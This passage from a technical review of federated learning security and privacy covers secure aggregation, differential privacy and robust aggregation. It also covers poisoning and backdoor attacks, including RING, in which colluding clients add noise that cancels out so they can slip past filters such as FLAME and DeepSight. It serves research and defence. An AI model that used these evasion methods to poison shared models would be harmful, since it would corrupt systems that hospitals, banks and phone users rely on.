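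The sum can still reveal a good deal. In Bonawitz and colleagues' keyboard example, the server may learn that somebody in the round typed a certain word, but not who. Some of the attacks described earlier recover whole sentences from an aggregate. The protection also depends on the other clients being genuine. If the server secretly ran all the clients except B, it could subtract their updates and obtain B's. When the server might be malicious, the protocol therefore needs an independent system for registering identities. The protocol can be set to withstand a server that colludes with just under a third of the clients. With 100 clients, the server could collude with up to 33, and the sum would still contain updates from at least 34 others.

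### Encryption, shared computation and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with encrypted numbers without being able to decrypt them. A toy version represents each number as a power of 2. The updates 3, 5 and 4 become 8, 32 and 16, and multiplying these gives 4,096, which is 2 to the power of 12, the sum of the updates. Real schemes also mix in randomness so that nobody can guess a number from its encrypted form. *Linkage on Security, Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes partial, somewhat and fully homomorphic schemes, which differ in how much calculation they allow. FedAvg needs little more than addition, but a median requires comparisons, which are much slower on encrypted data.

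Encryption hides updates from the server only if the server doesn't have the decryption key, and it is difficult to decide who should hold it instead. *Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) describes two earlier approaches, both unsatisfactory. If all clients must generate the key and decrypt together, the overhead is impractical for large federations. Giving every client the same key is faster but no longer keeps each client's gradient private. Encrypted updates are also large. In *RoFL* (2021), Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues tested one scheme that needed 664 kilobytes for 8,192 numbers, about 20 times their size at four bytes each.

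In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. Secure aggregation is a specialised form of it. Another form uses two servers, and each client splits its update into two random-looking parts:

| Client | Update | Part for server 1 | Part for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| B | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 5 |
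| Total | 12 | 19 | −7 |

The servers exchange only their totals, 19 and −7, which add up to 12. They can also check the clients' inputs with fairly little overhead. But if they pool the parts they received, they can read every update. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on conversations with companies, that organisations have struggled to set up servers that clients can trust not to collude, even when an outside non-profit runs one of them.

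Clients can instead send their updates to a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that gives them signed evidence of which program it is running. They encrypt the updates so that only an approved program inside the hardware can read them. The program decrypts the updates before working with them, so it can run complicated calculations at a reasonable speed.

| Technique | Who cannot read individual updates | What clients have to trust | Main cost |
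|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | The server | Enough of the other clients | Slow recovery from dropouts |
| Homomorphic encryption | Anyone without the key | Whoever holds the key | Large messages and slow calculations |
| Two servers | Either server alone | That the servers do not collude | A second, independent operator |
| Trusted hardware | The server's operator | The chip maker and the approved program | Special processors, and flaws that can leak secrets |

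### Differential privacy

None of these techniques limits what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy does, by making the result almost equally likely whether or not a particular person's data were included. Gu, Li and Xiong (2023), in *DP-BREM*, give the standard definition. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of possible results $S$,

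$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The number $\delta$ allows for a small chance of a larger leak. If it is zero, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a record was used by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. For an attacker who starts with a 50% guess, this gives:

| $\varepsilon$ | Odds grow by at most | Attacker's maximum confidence |
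|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% |
| 20 | 485 million times | Practically 100% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may learn much less. Still, an $\varepsilon$ of 20 guarantees almost nothing by itself.

Training usually achieves differential privacy through clipping and noise. Suppose the server clips the updates 3, 5 and 4 to a maximum size of 4. They become 3, 4 and 4 and add up to 11. Adding or removing one client can now change the total by at most 4, so the server adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. According to a formula that Gu and colleagues quote, noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ times the limit is enough when $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and

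$$\delta \ge \tfrac{4}{5}\, e^{-(\sigma\varepsilon)^2/2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\sigma$ has to be about 9.5, so the noise has a standard deviation of 38, which is large enough to hide a total of 11. With 10,000 clients, however, the same noise has a standard deviation of only 0.0038 in the average, which is why differential privacy suits large federations. Each further round reveals a little more, so the $\varepsilon$ for a whole training run is higher than for one round.

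The example protects a client's whole contribution, which makes sense when each client is one person's phone. A hospital's data cover many people, so Gu and colleagues instead protect individual records in cross-silo federations.

Who adds the noise also matters. In central differential privacy, a trusted server adds it once, to the total. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before sending its update, so the server never sees the exact update. If each of the 10,000 clients added noise with a standard deviation of 38, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of 0.38, a hundred times as much as with central noise. For this reason, Lycklama and colleagues consider local noise impractical in many situations.

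Secure aggregation offers a compromise. Each client adds noise of only 0.38, and the total has noise of 38, the same as if the server had added it. But that small amount protects an update only while the update stays hidden in the sum, and the server has to rely on clients to add their share.

### Why secrecy and filtering conflict

Robust aggregation rules don't work on masked updates. If three clients' updates are 3, 5 and 4, the median is 4, but if masking turns them into 20, −3 and −5, the median is −3, which is unrelated to the clients' data. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that masking therefore lets an attacker submit any erroneous update, and that the server may have no test data for detecting the damage. In principle, the clients could compute a median or run Krum through general multi-party computation, but Lycklama and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive.

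Masks can give an attacker another way to corrupt the model. If C subtracts 1 instead of 2 for the mask it shares with B, the total becomes 13, although C's update is honest. Bonawitz and colleagues prove that their protocol protects the privacy of honest clients, but not that the total is correct when some clients cheat.

Differential privacy conflicts with filtering for a different reason, which Gu and colleagues illustrate with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Changing the 5 to a 4 moves the average by 0.2 but the median by 1, so a private median needs five times as much noise. In a list of 1,000 numbers, the same change would move the average by 0.001 but could still move the median by 1. A median protects against extreme values by depending heavily on the few values in the middle, which makes those values harder to hide.

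### Proving that a hidden update is small

RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, lets the server enforce a size limit on updates it cannot read. Each client sends a commitment to its update, which hides the numbers but prevents the client from changing them later. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the numbers are within the limit without revealing anything else about them. The server rejects updates without a valid proof. RoFL also checks that the masks cancel out, which prevents the trick with the false mask.

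The proof has to rule out cheating with numbers that wrap around. Suppose the system limits the sum of the squared weights, and its arithmetic wraps around to 0 at 100. A client could then send a weight of 10, whose square, 100, would count as 0. RoFL therefore also requires clients to prove that every weight is small enough that its square doesn't wrap around.

Lycklama and colleagues tested the limit itself on two image tasks. The server picked 30 of 3,383 clients per round for recognizing handwritten digits, and 40 of 100 for CIFAR-10.

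| Attack | Without a limit | With a suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious client, one round | Plants a backdoor | Fails |
| One malicious client in every round, common inputs | Backdoor works on more than 95% of digits and 80% of photographs | Stays below 10% |
| One malicious client in every round, rare inputs | Not reported | Reaches 50% after 75 rounds (digits) or 500 (photographs) |

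Edge-case backdoors use rare inputs such as European-style 7s and Southwest Airlines planes. A limit on update size cannot stop these attacks because the model learns the false examples without large updates, much as it learns rare but genuine ones. The limit also becomes less effective as the attacker gains clients. In tests with digits, backdoors on common inputs almost never worked when up to 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but worked more than half the time at 26.7%.

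The team considers the remaining risk small because random selection makes such regular participation unlikely in a large federation, but this reasoning does not apply to a small group of hospitals.

The best limit changes during training, since honest clients' updates shrink as the model improves. The team set the limit at 1.5 times the median size of the clients' updates. Clients have to report these sizes, which reveals a little about them, but the median remains reliable if fewer than half of the clients lie.

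The proofs are expensive. To reduce the work, the server can check a random sample of weights, which it chooses only after clients have committed to their updates. If an attacker exceeds the limit on 0.5% of the weights, checking about 3,700 of them leaves a chance of roughly one in 100 million of missing it. An attack that changes fewer weights could escape, and the shortcut does not work for a limit on the sum of squares. The table shows the time per round for a federation with 48 clients:

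| Model | Weights | Secure aggregation only | Proofs for every weight | Proofs for a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 19,000 | 2 s | 122 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,216 s (estimate) | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,386 s (estimate) | 1,114 s |

Sampling does not reduce the traffic, which was about 25 times as high as with secure aggregation alone. For a model with 262,000 weights, each client uploaded 51 megabytes, or about 195 bytes per weight. At that rate, each client training a language model with a billion weights would upload 195 gigabytes per round. RoFL is therefore practical for small models, and perhaps for large ones when clients train only a small part of the weights.

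### Filtering inside trusted hardware

A program inside a trusted execution environment can read every update, apply FLAME or another filter, and release only the combined result. This allows filtering while keeping individual updates secret, and the checks can be much more complicated than a proof of size.

But the filter still has all its usual weaknesses, and its output can also expose clients. Krum selects a single client's update, so releasing the result would reveal that update unchanged, and anyone who received it could attempt gradient inversion. If the number of clients is odd, releasing a median reveals one client's exact value for each weight. The program could add noise before releasing the result, but a median would need far more noise than an average would.

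### Combining privacy with robustness

DP-BREM, which Gu and colleagues designed for cross-silo federations, avoids the median altogether. It builds on a method called learning from history, in which each client sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the client's gradient in round $t$, and $\beta$ sets how much weight earlier rounds receive. The server combines these running averages using centered clipping, with the combined momentum from the previous round as the reference point.

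The running average makes small, persistent attacks easier to tell apart from random variation. In the earlier example of an attack that stays close to honest updates, the attacker sent −0.13, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the honest mean of +0.02. If $\beta$ is 0.9 and honest values vary independently from round to round, the standard deviation of their running averages falls from 0.10 to about 0.023. An attacker who keeps sending −0.13 is then 6.5 standard deviations from the mean. Averaging helps less with non-IID data, because a hospital with unusual patients also differs from the others in the same direction every round.

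Because the server takes an average, one record has little effect on the result, and a modest amount of noise can hide that effect. DP-BREM adds this noise once, to the combined momentum. If each hospital instead added noise to its own gradients, the total noise would be larger and would partly obscure the differences that expose attackers.

DP-BREM needs a server that clients trust with their individual updates. DP-BREM+ removes this requirement by combining secure aggregation, proofs that inputs are valid, and noise the clients generate jointly. It protects privacy even if the server breaks the protocol, as long as most clients are honest. Gu and colleagues report that, on three image datasets, their approach was more accurate at the same level of privacy and resisted attacks better than the methods they compared it with. Their goal was to stop Byzantine attacks, so these results do not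 establish that DP-BREM stops backdoors.

### Does differential privacy also limit poisoning?

Theory gives good reason to expect that it does. If one client's data can barely change the model, a malicious client can barely change it either. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each client and a $\delta$ of zero, one attacker can make a given outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. But the limit weakens quickly as more attackers work together, and five can make the outcome up to 148 times as likely. The limit also holds only if attackers cannot avoid the clipping and noise. A guarantee for individual records gives much less protection, because a malicious client can falsify all its records at once.

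Experiments cited in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) support this expectation. Naseri and colleagues found that differential privacy made models more resistant to backdoors while keeping them useful, and Sun and colleagues suppressed backdoors with a small amount of noise. Xie and colleagues derived guaranteed limits on the effect of poisoning.

The 2026 paper shows how the same noise can help an attacker when clients add it themselves. Honest updates then look so random that filters struggle to distinguish them from malicious ones. An attacker who leaves out the noise has a stronger backdoor but is easier to spot. The team's attack, RING, avoids this trade-off by having the malicious clients add noise that cancels out, much like the masks in secure aggregation. Each client $j$ in a group of $m$ draws a random number $z_j$ and subtracts the group's average:

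$$\zeta_j = z_j - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k$$

Suppose three malicious clients each want to send +1, and they draw the random numbers 5, −1 and 2. They subtract the average, 2, from each number to get +3, −3 and 0, then add these to their updates and send 4, −2 and 1. Individually, these look like noisy updates, but they add up to 3, the full strength of the attack.

Li and colleagues tested this with 120 clients, 30 of which took part in each round, including six malicious ones. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on MNIST when $\varepsilon$ was 5. FreqFed is a filter that looks for unusual patterns in the frequencies that make up an update.

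| What the malicious clients add | No filter | Multi-Krum | FLAME | DeepSight | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The required noise | 97% | 77% | 69% | 96% | 12% |
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 11% | 11% | 100% |
| Noise that cancels out (RING) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FLAME and DeepSight stopped the attackers who left out the noise, but failed against RING. Multi-Krum and FreqFed, by contrast, kept nearly all the malicious updates and discarded more than half of the honest ones when attackers left out the noise. Across four datasets and six defences, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added the required noise and 51.9% for those who added none.

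RING works only if honest clients add enough noise to mask the malicious updates. When the team weakened the privacy protection to an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which reduced that noise, RING's success rate on MNIST fell to between 11% and 14% against Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed. RING also needs several malicious clients in the same round. With only two, their noise is exactly opposite, and one of the six filters cut the success rate on MNIST to 4%. When the server picked clients at random, RING still succeeded 81% to 98% of the time with 10% of clients malicious, but it became less reliable at 5%. Small federations are more exposed because a few colluding members make up a large share of the clients.

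The finding does not apply when a federation uses only central noise, because attackers cannot cancel noise that the server adds after combining the updates, and honest updates contain no noise for them to imitate. When Li and colleagues added strong central noise as a defence, RING's success rate fell from 99.9% to 42.5%, but the model's accuracy also fell from 88% to 11%, about the same as guessing. Honest clients in that test were also adding their own noise, so a federation using only central noise would probably lose less accuracy.

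## What protections do deployed systems use, and how exposed do they remain?

Operators have adopted techniques that hide clients' updates far more readily than rules that filter them. In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues reported that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in practice. Their examples included Google's Gboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of WeBank, a Chinese bank.

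### What software platforms offer

The same pattern appears in the software. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms. All 14 offer at least one privacy technique, but only three offer a robust aggregation rule. In the table, DP stands for differential privacy, HE for homomorphic encryption, MPC for secure multi-party computation, SA for secure aggregation and TEE for a trusted execution environment.

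| Platform | Developer | Purpose | Privacy techniques | Robust aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFF | Google | Simulation | DP | None |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | Simulation | DP | None |
| FATE | WeBank | Deployment | HE, MPC, SA | None |
| IBM FL | IBM | Deployment | DP, HE, MPC, SA | Krum |
| MindSpore FL | Huawei | Deployment | DP, MPC, SA, TEE | None |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Deployment | DP, HE, MPC | None |
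| FedLearner | ByteDance | Deployment | HE, MPC | None |
| FedScope | Alibaba | Both | DP, HE | Bulyan, Krum and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Both | DP, HE, MPC, SA | None |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | Simulation | DP, SA | None |
| FedML | University of Southern California | Both | DP, MPC, SA | None |
| FedLab | UESTC, China | Simulation | DP | None |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Simulation | DP | None |
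| Flower | University of Cambridge | Simulation | DP, SA | Bulyan, Krum |

Six of the platforms only simulate federations for research. Of the eight that can run real ones, two offer a robust rule.

The table lists only differential privacy for TFF, but Google's description of Gboard links to a secure aggregation function in TFF's documentation. The table also omits NVIDIA FLARE and Intel's OpenFL. Features change between versions, and an operator can leave an available rule switched off, so the table doesn't reliably show what a particular federation is running.

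Chen and colleagues also point out that more than half of the industrial platforms, five of the nine in their table, lack secure aggregation. But three of those five (PySyft, FedLearner and FedScope) offer homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation, which can also hide updates.

Operators have practical reasons to avoid robust rules. Chen and colleagues mention complexity, computing costs and the need for extra infrastructure. Some rules also make the model worse when nobody is attacking. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,000 clients that held non-IID data:

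| Rule | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

An operator who used Krum to guard against attacks would lose almost 40 percentage points of accuracy in every training run, even if no attack occurred. Norm clipping did not reduce accuracy in this test, and many federations already clip updates as part of differential privacy.

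### How Google protects Gboard

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes several layers of protection for Google's keyboard. A team separate from Gboard's runs the training service. The service combines updates immediately, keeps no log of individual ones and gives nobody access to them. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and code reviewers check that each training task combines at least a minimum number of updates. Only engineers with permission for a task can see its model after each round.

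Each phone also sends an attestation token, which helps the service turn away botnets (networks of devices under an attacker's control). The token contains no device identifier. The service discards the token and the phone's network address before combining the updates.

This makes phones hard to track, but it also rules out defences such as FoolsGold and FLDetector, which need to follow each client's behaviour over many rounds.

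Google uses differential privacy that covers everything one user contributes to limit what the finished models reveal. It released its first model with a formal guarantee, for Spanish, in February 2022. According to a 2024 review by Daly and colleagues, it had by then released more than thirty such models, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$.

An attacker who starts with 50% confidence in a guess can reach at most about 73% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.994, but near certainty when it is 13.69. The formal guarantee therefore provides little reassurance at the upper end of the range.

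These guarantees also depend on trusting the server to add the noise. In June 2023, Google released its first language model that combined this central noise with secure aggregation and a little noise from each phone. It predicted the next word in US English as well as the previous version did, and its privacy guarantee was stronger, with $\rho$, another measure of privacy loss, falling from 1.31 to 0.25. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better training practices, including pre-training on public text.

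Adding noise only on the phones has been a less convincing protection. Google used this method to train models that help Android users select text, but Daly and colleagues say the noise was too small for a meaningful formal privacy guarantee. Google instead relied on tests of how much the models had memorised.

Some of these privacy measures also limit poisoning. Clipping reduces the effect of an oversized update, but Daly and colleagues describe it as a step on the client. A compromised phone could therefore skip it unless the server also enforced the limit. Google also restricted how often a phone could contribute, for example to once every 144 hours, which allows at most seven contributions in a 38-day training run.

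### Training inside trusted hardware

Google's newest system, which Daly and colleagues (2026) describe, changes what clients can manipulate. A phone encrypts its training data and attaches a policy listing the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which itself runs on trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. The policies and the programs' code appear in a public log, which the phone checks before uploading anything. In the old system, a determined user could inspect the software on the phone but could not verify what the server did.

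The system also prevents leaks through repeated results. Suppose a program releases a noisy model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. The system lets it restart from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. If it restarted from round 195, it would release the model for round 200 again with different noise, and anyone who compared the two versions could learn more than either reveals alone.

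Because the server's hardware now computes the gradients, a malicious phone can upload false data but can no longer send an arbitrary update. This should make attacks considerably harder. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, attackers who could manipulate only their data needed at least 50 times as many clients as attackers who could send arbitrary updates. In Gboard, the size of the benefit would depend on how much false data a phone could upload and how the program limited that data's effect.

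The new arrangement concentrates other risks in trusted hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses. An attacker who broke its protection could read the original text, whereas the server in the old system received only updates. The key service is designed to make uploads permanently unreadable after a set time, which limits how much data a break-in could expose.

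### Apple, Meta, hospitals and banks

Apple has used federated learning for personalised speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard. Daly and colleagues' 2024 review cites an Apple design that relies on separate aggregators that do not collude. At Meta, phones compute updates and a server combines them inside trusted hardware, so the operator cannot read individual updates. Both designs protect confidentiality, but neither by itself prevents a client from sending a harmful update.

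Intel's OpenFL addresses that problem for organisations. It can run the training program in trusted hardware at each participant's site, and the server's own trusted hardware checks which program ran before accepting the update. A hospital or an intruder then cannot alter the program unnoticed, but can still give it mislabelled scans. WeBank's platform, FATE, offers encryption, multi-party computation and secure aggregation, but combines updates with ordinary FedAvg.

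Federations of hospitals or banks also rely on contracts and professional IT departments. These protections matter most when a federation has too few members for robust rules to offer their usual guarantees, as in Malkani's federation of four hospitals with two attackers. A contract may deter a dishonest member, but it doesn't stop an intruder who breaks into an honest member's systems.

### Official guidance

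In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists robust aggregation as the main defence against manipulated updates, but notes that motivated attackers can design updates to get past it. Clipping and differential privacy help to some extent, but usually reduce accuracy. For privacy, the agency recommends testing models with actual attacks as well as calculating $\varepsilon$, because operators often choose large values, such as the 19.61 used for the 2020 US census.

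Data protection authorities concentrate on confidentiality, but *TechDispatch #1/2025*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) produced with Spain's data protection agency, also covers poisoning. The two agencies are more optimistic than NIST and say operators can usually mitigate data poisoning by looking for outliers among the updates. They also suggest adding one client's update to the model and checking whether the predictions improve.

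Both checks need the individual updates, but secure aggregation, which the same document recommends, would hide them. An operator could combine the checks with secure aggregation by running the checks inside trusted hardware, which the authorities also list as a safeguard.

The EDPS and the Spanish agency advise operators not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous, and to assess each case separately. They also recommend encrypting the data stored on clients and maintaining ordinary security measures. Phones are especially vulnerable because their owners lack the expertise and resources of organisations.

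The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a British government blog post written from a regulator's perspective, likewise describes privacy technologies as "not a silver bullet". Organisations that use them still have to process personal information lawfully.

### How many clients could an attacker control?

Poisoning experiments often assume that the attacker controls 20% or more of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is unrealistic for phones. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need about 250 million devices to control 25% of them. They estimated that a cheap phone costs $25, which would put the hardware alone at more than $6 billion.

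They proposed much lower limits on the share of clients an attacker could compromise, based on published work and discussions with experts. An attacker who only falsifies data might reach 0.1% of clients. One who manipulates updates has to break into the devices and would reach about 0.01%. For Gboard, that is still 100,000 phones, worth $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code compatible with a changing app. Someone with that much access could probably make more money by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

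The team tested these shares in simulated federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 chosen per round. This table shows the model's accuracy with plain averaging:

| Task | No attack | 0.1% of clients falsify data | 0.01% of clients manipulate updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

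Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That is hard to reconcile with losses of nine and ten points in the last column, especially since they argue elsewhere that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a company. The paper's results for handwriting also conflict. Its results section reports a loss of about 5 points for falsified data and 2 for manipulated updates, almost the reverse of the table.

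These figures also give only the model's highest accuracy during training, so they can leave out a later collapse. Without a limit on update size, one enormous update can destroy the model in a single round. The best earlier version may still be good, but the operator has to notice the problem and restore it.

Small rounds also helped in these tests, because most rounds contained no attackers. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including at least one. A round of 6,500, like those that trained Gboard's Japanese model, has a 48% chance. Over 3,000 rounds of that size, about 1,430 would include at least one malicious client. Plain averaging without a limit on the size of updates would therefore be dangerous for Gboard, even against an attacker with a realistic share of the phones.

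The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, realistic attacks reduced accuracy by no more than about one point on any of the three tasks. In a longer test, 0.1% of clients manipulated their updates for 5,000 rounds. Accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. Limiting how much data each client could use also weakened data poisoning, though with plain averaging the remaining damage depended on the task.

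For banks and hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that falsified data had no effect in a federation of 50 organisations. They did not test manipulated updates there because they considered such attacks impractical. An intruder would have to stay inside a professionally run institution throughout training, or a member would have to break its contract and risk prosecution. This is a reasonable argument that such attacks are unlikely, but it offers no protection if an intrusion happens. The deserialization flaws in FLARE and FedML also show that software for organisations can have serious vulnerabilities.

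The study did not cover backdoors, and it assumed the operator already had adequate protection against fake accounts. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which runs one of these systems.

### Backdoors in less tidy conditions

In 2026, Chen and colleagues revisited the question for backdoor attacks. They simulated 100 clients and made between 1% and 10% of them malicious. The server used FedAvg and picked 10 clients at random in each round. The six tasks covered photographs, handwriting, news articles, film reviews, shopping records and hospital records. Training lasted 2,000 rounds for the image tasks and 500 for the others.

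The team ran each attack in an ideal setting and in a more practical one. In the ideal setting, clients generally had similar data, equally powerful devices and reliable connections. In the practical setting, the mix of classes varied from client to client, weaker devices did less training, and some updates never reached the server.

They also changed how to measure success. Researchers often report how well a backdoor works after the last round, but that can be misleading if the result keeps changing. Suppose a backdoor works 90% of the time after one round and 10% after the next, and continues to alternate. A report based on the last round could give either figure. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training:

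$$\text{BSA} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{t=T-R+1}^{T} a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the backdoor's success rate after round $t$, $T$ is the total number of rounds, and $R$ is one-tenth of $T$. The alternating backdoor would score 50%. The team also reported the standard deviation of the success rate (40 points in this example) and how accurate the model remained on its normal task.

In the ideal setting, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the tasks. In the practical setting, the results depended much more on the attack and the data:

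| Task | What happened in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| Hospital records (Texas100) | Edge-case backdoors worked consistently; distributed backdoors, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse |
| Shopping records (Purchase100) | A distributed backdoor worked well at one share of malicious clients, but the model's normal accuracy collapsed; model replacement mostly failed |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Several attacks still succeeded often, but success could vary a lot between rounds |
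| Film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AGNews) | Several attacks still succeeded often |

Adding more malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. The distributed backdoor on shopping records would be hard to hide because it lowered accuracy on the normal task, which an operator could monitor. The most worrying attacks kept working without harming the normal task, including edge-case backdoors on hospital records and the stronger attacks on text.

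These experiments show that ideal conditions can exaggerate the danger of backdoors, and that ordinary variation among clients is not enough to stop them. The team used no defences against poisoning, so the experiments don't show how well a protected system would do. The framework also includes attacks meant to ruin the model, but the March 2026 paper doesn't report those results or any privacy tests.

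The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to attackers being unable to choose which rounds they join. But as the paper defines them, the two settings also differ in the clients' data, devices and connections, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of random selection. Model replacement may have been at a particular disadvantage because it normally depends on enlarging the update. The team excluded enlargement from its practical threat model because it can harm normal accuracy. The paper does not give the scaling settings for each attack.

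The attacker also controlled a much larger share of the clients than Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones. One client in 100 is 100 times their limit for attackers who manipulate updates. A simulation of 100 clients is closer in size to a federation of organisations, but organisations usually take part in every round.

### How often would attackers be picked?

Chen and colleagues make two calculations about random selection, both for a server that picks 10 of 100 clients per round. The arithmetic is sound, but it could easily make an operator overconfident.

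The figure of 71 compromised clients comes from requiring a 99% chance of at least four in a round. If a fraction $p$ of clients is malicious, the condition is

$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3} \binom{10}{i} p^i (1-p)^{10-i} \ge 0.99$$

This treats the ten choices as independent, as if the server could pick the same client twice. A real server picks ten different clients. If $m$ of the 100 clients are malicious, the condition becomes

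$$1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3} \frac{\binom{m}{i}\binom{100-m}{10-i}}{\binom{100}{10}} \ge 0.99$$

and the attacker needs 69. The correction is small. It matters more that few attackers need a 99% chance in any one round, because they can wait for a favourable one.

The other figure, the 0.001% chance of being picked in five given rounds ($0.1^5$), applies to one particular client. An attacker may control several and may not mind which of them takes part. With 10 malicious clients among the 100, the chances are:

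| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| The server picks one particular malicious client in all of five given rounds | 0.001% |
| The server picks the same malicious client, whichever it is, in all five | 0.01% |
| Each of the five rounds includes at least one malicious client | 13% |
| A given round includes at least four malicious clients | 0.8% |
| At least one round out of 500 includes four or more | 98% |

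Each round has a 33% chance of containing no malicious clients, and so a 67% chance of containing at least one. The probability of five rounds in a row with at least one malicious client is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. Over 500 rounds, such a run is almost certain.

To use such a run, the attacker's clients would have to recognise a good moment and share information quickly. In a large federation with very few malicious clients, the wait could be much longer.

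### Have attackers poisoned a real federation?

NIST describes three poisoning attacks on real systems, none of which it identifies as federated. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, someone submitted many similar ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, to make it misclassify that type of ransomware.

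All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders supplied, as a federation does when it continues training after release. The attackers needed no access to the training software. The Gmail case also shows that attackers will produce false data on a huge scale if they stand to gain.

NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. Its list includes no federated case, which fits that view but is weak evidence that none has happened. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company could lose a few points of accuracy to an attack without realising it, because it doesn't know how good its model should have been. A backdoor could be even harder to notice.

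A federation that discovers an attack might struggle to find its source. NIST describes a technique that traces a model's bad behaviour to particular training examples, but a federated server normally has no examples to search. A service that discards all identifying information, as Gboard's does, also cannot look up which phones sent the updates.

Repairing the model could be difficult too. Most of the defences Khan and colleagues classified operate before the server combines the updates. The only one they list for use after training is FedRecover, which uses stored models to estimate what the honest updates would have been. Chen and colleagues note that it works well on simple images such as MNIST digits but not on CIFAR-10.

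## Is security or privacy the larger concern?

Mothukuri and colleagues concluded in 2021 that federated learning faces fewer privacy-specific threats than security threats. This difference in number is a reason for operators to prioritize security only if the threats are about equally likely and equally harmful, and if researchers agree on where one threat ends and the next begins.

### Why a count does not measure risk

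Researchers classify the threats differently. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list ten types of security attack. P V and colleagues list six general classes of attack, two of which, targeted and untargeted attacks, are meant to damage the model. The other four, reconstruction and three kinds of inference (about membership, classes and other properties of the data), are meant to extract information. By that count, privacy threats outnumber security threats two to one. The danger is the same in both surveys, but P V and colleagues split up inference, while Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues split up disruption into jamming, straggling and dropout. Li and colleagues also count eavesdropping as a privacy threat, although an unencrypted connection may also let an attacker alter updates.

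Even an agreed list would leave out how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. A simple measure of risk multiplies the two and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that threat $i$ causes harm in a given year, and $s_i$ is the cost if it does. Suppose a federation faces ten security threats, each with a 1% chance of causing $100,000 in damage. Their combined expected cost is $10,000 a year. One privacy threat with a 2% chance of causing $5 million in damage has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find because most of the evidence comes from experiments.

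Counting papers has a similar problem. If fifty poisoning papers all assume that the attacker controls a fifth of the clients and takes part in every round, they are not fifty independent pieces of evidence about real systems.

### The case for security

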